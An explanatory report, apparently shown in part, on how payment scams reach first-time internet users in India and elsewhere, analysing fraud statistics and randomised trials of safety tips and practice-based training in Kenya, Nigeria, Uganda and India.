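# Scam protection for first-time internet users and whether it holds up against AI-generated fraud

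## How payment scams reach new internet users and how protection is measured

Payment scams are frauds in which a criminal persuades someone to send money, usually over the phone or the internet. Banks, phone companies and governments fight them with safety tips, training, warnings on the payment screen, enforced delays, approval by a relative, screening of suspicious accounts and rules about who bears the loss. Criminals can now copy a relative's voice or use software to do the persuading, so some of these defences may no longer work. New internet users have very little practice in dealing with these scams.

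A first-time user here means someone in the first years of using the internet or digital payments. Many have had little schooling, share a phone with their family, or depend on a relative or shopkeeper to work the apps. India has many such users. The Press Information Bureau's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025) reports that more than 86% of Indian households now have an internet connection, but not everyone in a connected household is an experienced user, especially when several people share one phone. Worldwide, the share of people online rose from about 16% in 2005 to an estimated 74% in 2025, according to *Authorised Payment Fraud* (2026), a guide for policymakers by Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam. The guide adds that mobile banking brought many poorer people into the formal financial system but also gave fraudsters new people to target, often in countries with weak oversight.

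### How a UPI payment works

A new internet user in India is more likely to encounter the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) than any other payment system. UPI moves money between bank accounts by phone, and anyone with an Indian bank account linked to a mobile number can use it. It started in 2016 and had more than 491 million monthly users by June 2025, according to *To Pay or Not to Pay?* (2026), a study of how Indians decide whether to approve a payment. People use it to pay for vegetables, rent and gold.

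To pay, the user opens an app such as PhonePe, Google Pay or Paytm and scans a QR code or picks a recipient. The user then enters the amount, unless the code already contains it, and types a PIN. The money reaches the other account within seconds. Users need a PIN to send money but not to receive it, and a newcomer who doesn't know this can approve a payment while believing that money is coming in.

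The sender cannot reverse the payment. The bank has carried out an instruction that its customer gave and confirmed, and the recipient can spend the money or transfer it immediately. Transfers on some older services, such as PayPal and Venmo, can take from 30 minutes to five days to settle, and users can reverse them in that time. A UPI user who has made a mistake must go to the bank and the police and hope that some of the money is still in the account that received it.

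### The stages of a scam

*To Pay or Not to Pay?* analyzes 60 personal accounts of UPI fraud, mostly from online forums, and sorts them into four types. In the first, the fraudster poses as a company representative with an attractive offer. In the second, a QR code contains a larger amount than the victim expects. In the third, a screen makes an outgoing payment look like an incoming one. In the fourth, the payee address resembles a famous company's. People who write about fraud on forums are not typical first-time users, but in all four types someone contacts the victim and deceives them into sending money.

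Meena, a hypothetical user who bought her first smartphone last year, gets a message about a refund on her gas bill. This is the contact stage, which can happen almost anywhere on a phone. For *India Consumer Scam Report 2025*, Falvey and Hackwood (2025) surveyed about 500 Indian adults online. Among those who had fallen for a scam, 46% named messaging apps as a route, 37% text messages, 33% email and 32% voice calls (people could name several). Phone networks and online platforms can act at this stage by blocking numbers, accounts and adverts before Meena sees anything.

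Then a man rings, says he is from the gas company, and gains her trust by being patient and helpful. After a while he says that the refund expires today and that she should keep it to herself. Victims in the same survey named time pressure most often as the tactic that worked on them (40%), followed by secrecy (33%) and a show of authority (30%). Tips and awareness messages are meant to prepare Meena for this conversation, as is practice-based training, in which people respond to simulated scams and get feedback.

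The caller now gives the payment instruction, telling Meena to open the app and approve the refund. Her protection at this point is mostly a verification routine, a fixed habit of stopping and checking a request through a channel the user already trusts, such as the phone number printed on an old gas bill. She can hang up and ring that number without having to decide whether the caller is lying.

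If she opens the app instead, the remaining defences are in the app and at the bank. The app may show a warning. A payee-name check shows her the registered name of the receiving account, which will not be the gas company's. A cooling-off delay holds the payment for a while so she can cancel it. Under trusted-person approval, someone she chose earlier must also agree to a large transfer. The bank may also hold the payment because it looks out of character. If none of these stops her, she types the PIN and the transfer goes through.

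The money arrives in a mule account, a bank account that thieves use to receive stolen money and pass it on. From there it moves through further layers of such accounts, often opened under false identities. Tracing it takes the police a long time, which is why The Week's *How gaps in banking system and policing are fuelling cyber fraud* (2026) stresses the "golden hour" after a fraud, when a report does the most good. Banks can look for mule accounts in advance, and they can freeze money that a victim reports quickly. The number of accounts is enormous. By the end of June 2026 the government had shared with banks and other firms a list of more than 32 lakh accounts that had served as a first stop for stolen money, according to IMPRI's *Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C)*. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.)

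Victims recover very little of the money they lose. Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud Complaints Continue To Rise; Maharashtra Records Highest Losses* cites Home Ministry figures that put reported losses from 2021 to May 2026 at ₹64,447 crore. The authorities froze ₹10,718 crore of that, and victims got back ₹323 crore, about 0.5% of the reported losses. Freezing seems to be improving, although frozen money still has to be returned to victims. Banks put holds on 29% of reported losses in the first half of 2026. The share was about 15% for 2021 to 2025, calculated from totals that Ranjan (2026), in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*, took from a government reply to parliament. When money can't be recovered, liability rules decide whether the customer or a company bears the loss.

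### Why the victim now sends the money

Meena's case is an authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the payment. In unauthorised fraud, criminals steal passwords or break into systems and move the money without the owner's knowledge. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) describes account takeover as now negligible in India and most fraud as APP fraud.

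The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) credits its own security rules for the first half of that change. It made two-factor authentication compulsory for digital payments, so a stolen password is not enough to make one. It also restricted who may store card numbers. These measures check that the account holder is making the payment, so an APP fraud passes every check because the victim makes the payment themselves. The rest of the change came from instant transfer, which moves the money before the victim has had time to think.

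Account takeover may be too common to call "negligible". In Falvey and Hackwood's survey, 30% of victims reported it, through stolen passwords, stolen one-time codes or a hijacked phone number. The sample was small, respondents could choose more than one answer, and a victim tricked into reading out a code might report it as either kind of fraud. Still, first-time users need to learn to keep codes secret as well as to be careful when sending money, because learning one does not teach them the other.

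### What the fraud reports count

India's headline figures come from the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal (NCRP), which the Home Ministry set up in 2019. Victims can also call a helpline, 1930. The table shows the yearly figures from the RBI's paper alongside the Home Ministry's count of fraud complaints, which The CSR Journal reported in *Cyber Fraud Complaints Result in Rs 55,659 Crore Loss Over Five Years*.

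| Year | Frauds reported (RBI) | Value in ₹ crore (RBI) | Complaints (Home Ministry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.6 lakh | 551 | 2.6 lakh |
| 2022 | 6.9 lakh | 2,290 | 6.9 lakh |
| 2023 | 13.1 lakh | 7,465 | 13.1 lakh |
| 2024 | 24 lakh | 22,848 | 19.2 lakh |
| 2025 | 28 lakh | 22,931 | 24 lakh |

Reported losses rose about fortyfold in four years, to roughly $2.5 billion, with nearly all of the growth coming before 2025. From 2024 to 2025, they rose by less than half a per cent according to the RBI, but fell slightly, to ₹22,495 crore, according to the Home Ministry.

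The two case counts match until 2023, then diverge. *Panel turns heat on big tech* (Singh, 2026) reports about 28.15 lakh cybercrime complaints for 2025, apparently of every kind, so the RBI's 28 lakh probably includes complaints unrelated to payments. If that is right, part of the RBI's jump in 2024 comes from a change in what it counted, and the Home Ministry's column is the better measure of the number of payment frauds.

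Outlook Money reports official figures of more than 12.7 lakh complaints and ₹10,178 crore in losses for 2026 up to June. Doubling these gives about 25 lakh complaints and ₹20,400 crore for the year. That is less money than was lost in 2025, but the gap may close because first counts tend to grow. In early January 2026, IANS reported losses of ₹19,813 crore for 2025. By mid-February, Sharma reported ₹22,495 crore in *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (2026). An upward revision of the same size would bring 2026 about level with 2025.

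All these numbers include a fraud only if somebody reports it. IndiaSpend's *How India's Cyber Crime Incidence Is Rising* notes that reports have climbed alongside access to phones and the internet. The count also rises when more people learn of the helpline, even if fraud stays the same, and it misses victims who are too ashamed to report or have never heard of the portal. In Falvey and Hackwood's survey, 14% of victims reported to nobody and only 37% went to the police. First-time users may well report less, since these victims were comfortable enough online to fill in a web survey.

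The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026) reports just 29,758 police cases of cyber fraud for 2024, against 19.2 lakh complaints to the portal that year. Only 723 of those cases were classed as e-wallet or UPI fraud. Telangana alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the national total, which surely reflects how its police register cases more than where India's fraudsters find their victims.

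The rupee totals are also heavily weighted towards people with savings. According to Singh, investment fraud made up over 75% of the 2025 losses, and according to the RBI, payments above ₹10,000 make up about 98.5% of the value of reported fraud. A first-time user's loss of ₹3,000 barely changes the national total, even if the household badly needed the money. A defence could therefore protect millions of such users without visibly changing the yearly figures.

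### How to tell whether a defence works

The best way to find out whether a defence works is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to get the defence or to go without it (the control group). Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if the group with the defence later does better by more than luck would explain, the defence is the likely cause. Without random assignment, people who take scam training may do better only because careful people are more likely to sign up.

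Trials report their results mainly in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. In *To Pay or Not to Pay?*, 46 people used a simulated payment app and made the right choice 65% of the time without safety prompts and 83% of the time with them. The gain was about 17 percentage points before rounding, or a relative improvement of 26%. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers use it to compare results from tests with different scales. If a lesson raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average person who took it scores about as well as someone at the 58th percentile of those who didn't.

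What a trial measures matters as much as the size of the effect it finds. The weakest measure is knowledge, such as whether people can repeat a rule about PINs. Someone might recite the rule in the morning and forget it that afternoon when a friendly caller tells them to hurry.

A stronger measure is scam discernment, the ability to tell scams from genuine messages. A fair test includes both, because someone who rejects every message catches every scam but also rejects the bank's real alert and a nephew's real request for bus fare. This over-caution would earn a perfect score on a test made up only of scams. It also harms first-time users, because those frightened off digital payments lose the benefits of using them.

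Behaviour in a simulated scam is even better evidence, because people have to act and not just judge. The simulated payment app is a mild version because participants knew they were in a study and their own money wasn't at risk. A surprise test call some weeks after training is more realistic, but researchers still can't ethically use the fear and pressure that a real criminal would.

The most important outcome is how much money people lose, but few trials are large or long enough to measure it. Falvey and Hackwood found that 10% of adults had fallen for a scam in the past year. If training cut that to 8%, it would spare many people, but by the usual statistical standards a trial would need to follow roughly 3,200 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A test of knowledge can be done with a few hundred people in an afternoon.

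National losses, which cover everybody and which governments like to cite, are poor evidence on their own about any single defence. Reporting habits, police work, types of scam and several other safeguards all change at the same time. Jones and colleagues recommend adding fraud questions to national crime surveys, as England and Wales have done, which would at least capture victims who never file a report. To attribute a fall in losses to one measure, researchers would still need a comparison group, such as similar customers at a bank that had not yet introduced it.

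## Tips and awareness messages

Safety tips are the cheapest defence against scams, because a bank can text them to every customer without anyone redesigning a payment app. The theory behind them, which researchers call the information deficit model, is that people fall for scams because they lack some fact, such as what a fake link looks like, and will act differently once they know it. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) argue in *ShieldUp!*, a study of a scam-training game in India, that this model fits scams poorly because fraudsters deliberately make people frightened, excited or greedy, and people in that state act on impulse without using what they know.

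### Common advice

Many tips describe surface cues. SSB Bank's *Awareness Campaign*, a typical Indian bank page, advises customers to check the spelling of web addresses. Other tips are rules of conduct. A 2021 rap video from the RBI told people not to share PINs, one-time codes or account details over the phone, according to Money9's *RBI releases hip video to help you stay away from fraudulent transactions* (2021).

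Looking for spelling mistakes and never sharing a PIN would do little to protect Meena, the hypothetical newcomer whose caller promised her a gas refund. A phone call has no spelling to check, and she doesn't share her PIN but enters it in her own app, as she would for any payment. The PIN rule mostly protects against account takeover, not authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Meena needs to know that UPI users never enter a PIN to receive money.

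### The Kenyan trial

The most informative test of ordinary tips comes from Kenya, where mobile money is part of daily life. *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) used real text messages collected from Twitter and from the country's largest fraud-detection Facebook group. Research assistants sorted them into scams and genuine messages. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only the messages that the assistants disagreed about or felt unsure of, and from these chose eight scams and four genuine messages from banks and phone companies.

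A thousand Kenyans from an online survey panel judged the messages in two blocks of six. Each block had four scams and two genuine messages, but nobody told the participants how many scams to expect. They rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 5. Between the blocks, a randomly chosen half of them spent a little over a minute clicking through an infographic of five common tips, which warned about spelling and grammar mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords.

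The researchers also paid a random half of the sample 10 shillings, about 9 US cents, for each correct answer. They drew this half separately from the tips half, which made four groups of roughly 250 people: tips only, payment only, both, and neither. The payment was a check on carelessness, since people in an ordinary survey lose no money by answering wrongly.

In the first block, before anyone saw a tip, people correctly identified 74% of scams and 66% of genuine messages. The table shows how results in the second block differed from those of the group that received neither tips nor payment, after adjusting for first-block scores and personal characteristics.

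| | Neither tips nor payment | Change with tips | Change with tips and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams judged correctly | 69% | +8 points | +8 points |
| Genuine messages judged correctly | 71% | −9 points | −7 points |
| All messages judged correctly | 70% | +2 points (could be luck) | +3 points (borderline) |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.20 | +0.12 | +0.08 (borderline) |

People who saw the tips caught more scams but also rejected more genuine messages. Overall accuracy rose slightly because two thirds of the test messages were scams. With equal numbers of each, the 8-point gain on scams and the 9-point loss on genuine messages would have roughly cancelled out. Payment made no difference to accuracy in the first block, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

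Participants became more confident anyway, mainly in their judgements about scams. Kubilay and colleagues found some evidence that the people who gained confidence were also the ones who improved, which makes the increase less worrying. The test was still difficult. Only 2% of participants got all twelve messages right, according to *Can providing information to consumers about scams mitigate victimization?*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

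The tips made users less accurate on genuine messages because real companies send texts that look like scams. Seven of the eight scams contained at least one of the signs in the infographic, but so did two of the four genuine messages, and accuracy clearly dropped only on those two. In this set, a warning sign was just 1.75 times as common in scams as in genuine messages. If one message in ten is a scam, a sign raises the chance of fraud from 10% to only about 16%, so a user who rejects every message with a sign will mostly reject genuine ones.

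People who saw the tips also did better on the one scam with no warning signs. This suggests that the tips made people warier in general as well as teaching them what to look for, though a single message is weak evidence.

### Better discernment or more suspicion

Psychologists have a standard way to separate those two effects. It assumes that every message arouses some suspicion in the reader, and that the reader calls any message above a certain threshold a scam. Scams arouse more suspicion than genuine messages on average, but the two overlap. Better discernment means that the gap between them has widened. If the reader only becomes more suspicious, the threshold drops, and the reader labels more scams and more genuine messages as scams.

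The distance between the two kinds is a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of scams the reader calls scams, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine messages the reader calls scams. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who guesses has a d′ of zero.

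Without tips, the Kenyan hit rate was 69% and the false-alarm rate 29%, which gives 0.50 − (−0.55), or 1.05. With tips but no payment, the rates were 77% and 38%, which gives 0.74 − (−0.31), or about 1.04. Discernment was practically unchanged, and the threshold had dropped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. (These are group averages, so some individuals may have improved while others got worse.)

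The table applies these rates to someone who receives 1,000 messages, 100 of which are scams. The last row shows a hypothetical lesson that raises the hit rate as much as the tips did without adding false alarms.

| | d′ | Scams caught, of 100 | Genuine messages rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 1.05 | 69 | 261 |
| Tips | 1.04 | 77 | 342 |
| Imaginary better lesson | 1.29 | 77 | 261 |

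With tips, this user catches 8 more scams and rejects 81 more genuine messages, or about ten for every extra scam caught. If only one message in a hundred is a scam, the user rejects about 110 more genuine messages for every extra scam caught. The imaginary lesson gives the same protection without this increase in rejected genuine messages. Real users surely reject far fewer than 29% of their bank's messages, because most are easier to judge than the ones in the trial, but any rise in general suspicion makes users reject more genuine messages as well as more scams.

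The tips can still save money overall, since believing a scam usually costs more than ignoring a genuine message. Suppose the first costs ₹3,000 and the second costs ₹100 in missed bills and wasted trips. When one message in ten is a scam, the tips save this user ₹24,000 and cost ₹8,100. When one in a hundred is a scam, they save ₹2,400 and cost about ₹8,900. A mass campaign could therefore help people whom scammers constantly target and harm people who rarely hear from them, because it sends both groups the same advice.

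### The Nigerian trial

People may need more teaching than a minute of tips. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* with 780 people in Zaria, northern Nigeria. They recruited the participants, nearly nine in ten of whom owned a business, through Amana Market, an online platform for agricultural trade.

One experiment randomly divided participants into four equal groups. The first got no anti-fraud teaching, and the second read a general warning. The third also heard and read seven signs of fraud, such as false urgency or an offer too good to be true, wrote them down from memory, and heard them again to fill in the gaps. The fourth got all this plus worked examples, in a 25-minute lesson. Everyone then judged 20 invented calls, texts and emails, half of them fraudulent.

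People who received no lesson correctly judged 67% of the frauds and 55% of the genuine messages. None of the lessons improved overall accuracy. After the most comprehensive lesson, people scored about 3 points higher on frauds, which could easily be chance, and about 5 points lower on genuine messages, which is a borderline result. Applying those changes to the no-lesson scores gives a d′ of about 0.53, compared with 0.57 without a lesson, where a higher d′ means people are better at telling frauds from genuine messages. The trial could have missed an improvement in overall accuracy of less than about 3 points, but that would be a small gain for a 25-minute lesson tested immediately afterwards.

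Confidence rose by 3% to 5% in the two groups that learned the signs. Trust in digital financial services also rose, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the rise was clear only in the group that learned the signs without examples. People in that group also said they were more likely to use banks in future. IPA's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria* reports this as trained people being "ten percent more likely to use formal banking services", but the researchers measured intentions, not use. Greater trust is welcome if it brings people into useful services, but less so if they feel safer without being any better at spotting fraud.

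Four weeks later, people in all three taught groups scored 15% to 17% higher than the untaught group on a three-question phone quiz about the signs of fraud. The group that had read only the general warning did as well as the others, although nobody had taught it the seven signs. The higher scores may reflect greater alertness to fraud more than memory of the lesson.

Byrne and colleagues also tested a way for people to check a sender without judging the message. Each participant was assigned or chose a five-digit code and was told that genuine messages would include it. Three weeks later, the researchers texted all participants to ask for their month and year of birth, and included the code in a random half of the texts. About 28% replied to texts with the code and 25% to texts without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

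The researchers wanted to know whether a code would encourage people to answer genuine messages. For fraud protection, it matters more that 25% of recipients answered a text that asked for personal details and lacked the promised code. A scammer would send just such a text, and a code protects only people who refuse messages without it. Among people who had chosen their own code, about 30% answered a text that lacked it, compared with 20% of those with an assigned code. Choosing a code seems to have made people more willing to reply but no more insistent on proof. This was a weak test of whether codes protect people, because many non-repliers said they were busy or forgot.

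Neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian study followed people to see whether they lost money. A planned successor, *Reducing Non-Institutional Fraud and Building Trust in a Digital Market Platform* (Jang, King and Putman, 2023), was to record who complied with scammers and who lost money. The field trial would assign 3,612 Amana Market users to a control group, phone lessons on the signs of fraud, or codes. Its registry entry dates from August 2023 and contains no results.

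### Indian awareness campaigns

India runs awareness campaigns on a larger scale than any trial could. The RBI's *Annual Report* (2026) describes messages in Hindi, English and 11 regional languages, and year-round television and radio campaigns. Only some of these campaigns are about fraud. Of the 24 listed for 2025-26, two name "digital arrest", in which criminals pose as police or judges and frighten people into paying. Many of the others cover topics such as unclaimed deposits and cheque clearing.

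Indian phone companies play callers a recorded government warning seven or eight times a day, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' 2025 reply to parliament, *Rise in Instances of Cyber Arrest Scams*. In 2024, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the UPI payment system, launched a campaign called *Main Moorkh Nahi Hoon* ("I am not a fool"). NPCI says the campaign includes six films in 11 languages, featuring the actor Pankaj Tripathi.

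None of these bodies appears to have published an evaluation that measures losses. In 2020 the RBI sought a firm to carry out a "comprehensive scientific outcome analysis" of its campaigns, DT Next reported, and it invited proposals again in 2022, according to Udayavani's *RBI proposes to assess impact of its financial literacy campaigns* (2022). The RBI's *Annual Report 2023-24* records that an assessment was finished in May 2023 and was helping to refine the strategy, but includes none of its findings. By May 2026 another assessment was under way, this time with a plan to measure behaviour.

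Banks have also commissioned evaluations, but of broader programmes. Ipsos, a research firm, assessed a financial-education project for HDFC Bank in *Impact Assessment of Dhanchayat* (2023). Axis Bank's *CSC Academy Impact Assessment Report for the Year 2022-23* covers vans that show financial-literacy videos in remote areas, where they reach the audience relevant to this report. Both programmes aimed to teach people about money in general, so even good results would be weak evidence that scam tips work.

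The numbers advertisers publish measure reach. e4m's *Case Studies* includes an award entry for a "UPI Safety" campaign that lists 945 crore impressions (9.45 billion appearances on a screen) and 328 crore video views. The entry is in the category "Most Effective Anti-fraud solution", but its results section has no figure for fraud.

Official fraud figures are also inconclusive. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), whose count is separate from the NCRP totals and much smaller, shows UPI fraud rising from ₹242 crore in 2021-22 to ₹1,087 crore in 2023-24, then falling by about 10% to ₹981 crore the next year, around the time of NPCI's films. But fraud reached ₹805 crore in the first eight months of 2025-26, a pace of about ₹1,200 crore for the full year. Campaigns ran throughout, alongside new bank controls and rapid growth in UPI, so the figures can't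 isolate the campaigns' effect.

A proper test would have been fairly easy. Phone companies could have started the recorded warning a few months early in some randomly chosen districts, and the government could have compared fraud complaints and losses there with those in the other districts. The test would also have needed a survey of victims, because publicity for the helpline increases reporting.

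### The case for tips

The best argument for tips is that they cost so little that even a tiny effect would justify them. If a campaign reaches 10 crore people and saves one in 10,000 of them from losing ₹3,000, it prevents ₹3 crore in losses. A trial with 1,000 people could never detect an effect that small, so the disappointing results from Kenya and Nigeria don't rule it out. But wide reach also multiplies any harm. If one person in 1,000 loses ₹300 by ignoring a genuine message, those losses cancel out the ₹3 crore benefit.

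There is some direct evidence that tips help. The Kenyan participants did catch more scams. When Kubilay and colleagues looked only at the easier messages, tips improved detection of scams without reducing accuracy on genuine messages. Everyday messages are probably easier than the ones in the trial, so its average result may understate the benefit of tips. But the participants read the tips moments before a test that they knew was about scams, while Meena might have heard hers weeks before the call.

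Research in richer countries has had mixed results. Byrne and colleagues list several studies in which teaching reduced susceptibility to fraud, in one case for six months, and others in which it had no effect. *Financial fraud in developing countries* (2023), a column by Kubilay's team about their trial, describes the effects on investment and telemarketing fraud as weak or absent and mostly short-lived. It adds that scammers also read the tips and can adjust their messages.

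MicroSave's *Decoding the extent and exposure of financial fraud among DFS customers* (2023) is more positive, reporting that users of digital financial services who know about new kinds of fraud are better at avoiding them. But the study was descriptive, and careful people may simply read more about fraud. Even the advertising agency behind NPCI's campaign seems to doubt that films alone are enough. In its award entry, Kyoorius' *Main Moorkh Nahi Hoon*, the agency says the campaign had to "move beyond passive awareness" and added audio quizzes.

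The wording of a tip probably matters more than how often people hear it. Genuine companies also send shortened links and make spelling mistakes, so warnings about those will always produce false alarms. Tips based on facts without exceptions avoid this problem. For example, nobody needs a UPI PIN to receive money. Open's *Is Maharashtra Turning Cybercrime Into Cinema?* describes a Maharashtra police film that explains another such fact, that Indian law has no such thing as a digital arrest. People can reject every request that contradicts these facts without turning away a genuine one. Such tips could in principle work like the imaginary lesson in the table, but the Kenyan infographic and the Nigerian lessons mixed firm rules with surface cues, so neither trial measured the effect of firm rules alone.

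## Training through practice

Practice-based training lets people rehearse their response to a scam, because people who know a rule may not use it under pressure. Some programmes train people to recognise manipulation. Others train them to follow a fixed routine whenever a stranger asks for money or a PIN, even if nothing seems wrong.

### Inoculation against manipulation

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they build up resistance to disease after a vaccine. In this approach, called inoculation, a trainer first warns people that someone will try to manipulate them. The trainer then shows them a weakened form of the manipulation, such as a fake prize offer in a game where they can't lose real money. Finally, the trainer gives a rebuttal that explains the trick and how to answer it.

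The Indian mobile game ShieldUp! lets players practice responding to scams. Roy and colleagues collected 31 victims' stories and traced each one from what first caught the victim's attention to the final loss. They chose six tactics to teach: claiming authority, inventing deadlines, stirring up fear or greed, showing fake testimonials, building from a small request to a large one, and appealing to the victim's sense of duty. Players meet these tactics in stories that get harder and choose how to respond. The game explains the tactic after each story, and a quiz at the end tests what players remember.

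Roy and colleagues teach scammers' tactics because particular scams go out of date quickly. Meena, whose caller promised her a gas refund, may never have heard of refund scams. But if she has practised with a fake job offer that "closes today", she might notice the same tactic when the caller says her refund expires today.

Honest businesses use some of the same tactics. Shops hold sales that end at midnight, and real bank officials speak with authority. A player who learns to distrust every deadline could reject genuine offers, the same over-caution that ordinary tips produced in Kenya.

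### The stop, check, act routine

A verification routine avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on judging the caller. According to IPA's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, interviews with fraud victims showed that scammers create false urgency, discourage reflection, and keep victims from consulting anyone. The interviews led to a three-step routine, which the training compares to crossing a road.

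"Stop" means noticing the risk and ending the conversation, so the caller can no longer rush the user. "Check" means asking a person or source the user already trusts. "Act" means responding to what the user learns, such as by refusing the request and reporting the number. If Meena rings her gas company and it has no record of a refund, she reports the caller. If the company confirms the refund, she still gets her money and has only lost ten minutes.

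The routine has weak points too. Meena has to remember to start it while a friendly man is talking, and she needs a trusted number that someone will answer. If she searches online for the gas company's helpline, she may find a fake one. Roy and colleagues list fake customer-care services among India's most common scams.

### The Ugandan trial

The main test of this routine is a randomised trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda, reported in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026). The game, *Beera Mubangule* ("Be Ready"), is an audio story that people play by pressing keys on any basic phone, so they need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. Players reached it through a free menu on the Airtel network.

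In the game, players followed Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business, through several scams, including a caller who wanted a PIN, another who pretended to work for the mobile money company, and a prize that was too good to be true. Players had to choose a response under time pressure and then heard the consequences. The game took 18 minutes on average. Of those who started it, 93% finished both levels, and 58% of the finishers played more than once.

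Six to nine months later, the researchers surveyed participants about their experiences. The table shows IPA's published results. IPA describes all the differences as statistically significant.

| Survey answer | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Lost money to fraud (women only) | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Shared their phone, SIM or PIN details | 19.7% | 17.6% |
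| Checked for unknown SIM cards registered under their ID | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| Reported a fraud attempt | 23.2% | 35.6% |
| Made a formal complaint of any kind | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Saved through mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Women seem to have benefited most from the training. The rate of loss was 5.7% among both trained women and trained users overall, but untrained women had a higher rate than untrained users overall. Men's rate must therefore have fallen by less than the overall 1.4 points. If half the participants were women, the men's rate would have fallen only from about 5.9% to 5.7%.

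Trained users also borrowed more through mobile money and were more likely to feel safe using it, so the game did not frighten people away from the service. They could still have become too cautious, for example by hanging up on the real phone company. None of the published results shows how they treated genuine calls and messages.

To compare the game with ordinary reminders, Bird and Mazer also sent the same fraud-prevention text messages to some trained users and some untrained ones. Among the untrained, the texts raised "capability", a combined score for knowledge, attitudes and protective habits, by only 0.026 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th to the 51st percentile, and chance could easily explain it. The game clearly improved all three parts of the score. Bird and Mazer add that financial education usually changes knowledge about twice as much as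 behavior, whereas the game changed both by similar amounts.

The comparison only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that practice made the difference, because the game and the texts differed in almost every way. The game was an 18-minute spoken story with characters, while the texts were short and had to be read. A better test would give one group the full game and another group the same story without choices. In Nigeria, a 25-minute lesson with worked examples failed to improve people's judgement, which suggests that time alone isn't enough, although the country and the test were different.

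### What the Ugandan headline figures mean

Bird and Mazer's brief summarises the main result as trained users "losing 20% less money to fraud". In IPA's figures, however, the drop of about 20% is in the share of people who lost any money, which fell by 1.4 percentage points from 7.1%. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's article *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* uses both versions as if they were equivalent. They would be equivalent only if the average victim lost the same amount with or without training.

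The brief's own forecast shows which version is right. Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the game to Uganda's 11.4 million reachable mobile money users would prevent 160,000 to 205,000 frauds a year. The lower number is 1.4% of 11.4 million. The upper number is what a 20% cut would achieve if 9% of users fell victim each year, which is the rate they quote for Uganda. They value these prevented frauds at $3.5 million to $4.5 million, or about $22 each, which is the average loss in a separate survey. So the 20% is almost certainly a fall in the number of victims, and the savings are an estimate that assumes the prevented frauds would have been of average size. (IPA's article also mentions a "2.4 percent reduction", but its forecast of 14,000 fewer victims per million users fits 1.4 points, so the 2.4 is probably a slip.)

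The brief also reports that the training increased fraud complaints to Uganda's communications regulator by 67%. But its detailed results show a rise of 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%, which is an increase of about 51%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because a 67% increase would need a base of about 0.54%, which appears nowhere in the brief. The 0.36-point figure is safer to use. It means that about 11 in every 1,000 users who received both the training and the reminder texts complained, instead of 7.

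*Building critical capabilities against digital deception*, a 2026 conference abstract by Bird and Mazer, measures fraud losses through a survey and complaints to the regulator through official records. The survey also covered formal complaints, and 18.7% of untrained users said they had made one, compared with a base rate of 0.7% in the regulator's records. Many people may have complained to their phone company instead, which the survey would count. Some may also have exaggerated, and trained users had a particular reason to do so, because the game had taught them that reporting is the right thing to do. The official records don't rely on users' own accounts, and they also show an increase in complaints.

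No official record confirms the fall in losses. For every 1,000 people in each group, 71 untrained and 57 trained users reported a loss in the survey. The survey can't rule out that the trained group also had 71 victims per 1,000, 14 of whom were too embarrassed to admit it after the training.

People dropping out before the follow-up (attrition) could distort the result in the same way. If trained victims were less likely than untrained victims to answer the survey, training would look more effective than it was. The brief gives no response rate. By the usual test, a difference of 1.4 points at these rates would need about 2,300 people in each group to be statistically significant, so at least about 4,700 people probably answered. That could still be as little as 17% of the participants. Even heavy attrition wouldn't distort the result if it were the same in both groups, but readers need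 each group's response rate to check this.

Even a smaller effect would probably be worth paying for. Taken at face value, the results mean the game prevented one person from losing money for about every 70 people trained. At $22 a loss, that is worth about 31 cents per user, while delivery at commercial phone rates would cost about 7 cents. Bird and Mazer put the benefits at 4.4 to 5.7 times the cost, or more than 100 times if phone companies carry the game for free. The second ratio overstates the return because it leaves out the phone companies' costs. If biased answers and attrition accounted for half the measured effect, the benefits would still be about twice the commercial cost.

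### ShieldUp! in India

Roy and colleagues tested ShieldUp! on 3,000 people in India, whom they randomly divided into three groups. One group played the game for about 15 minutes. The second spent about 10 minutes on scam-awareness videos and safety tips. The third played Chrome Dino, an unrelated game, for about 8 minutes.

Everyone took a scam test before and after, with five fraudulent scenarios and five genuine ones. Participants clicked through each scenario on a mock-up of a phone or web page, then said how likely they were to continue, whether they thought it was a scam, and how confident they were. The researchers had written more than 40 storylines, each with a scam version and a genuine version, and tested the best on several hundred people before choosing the final ten.

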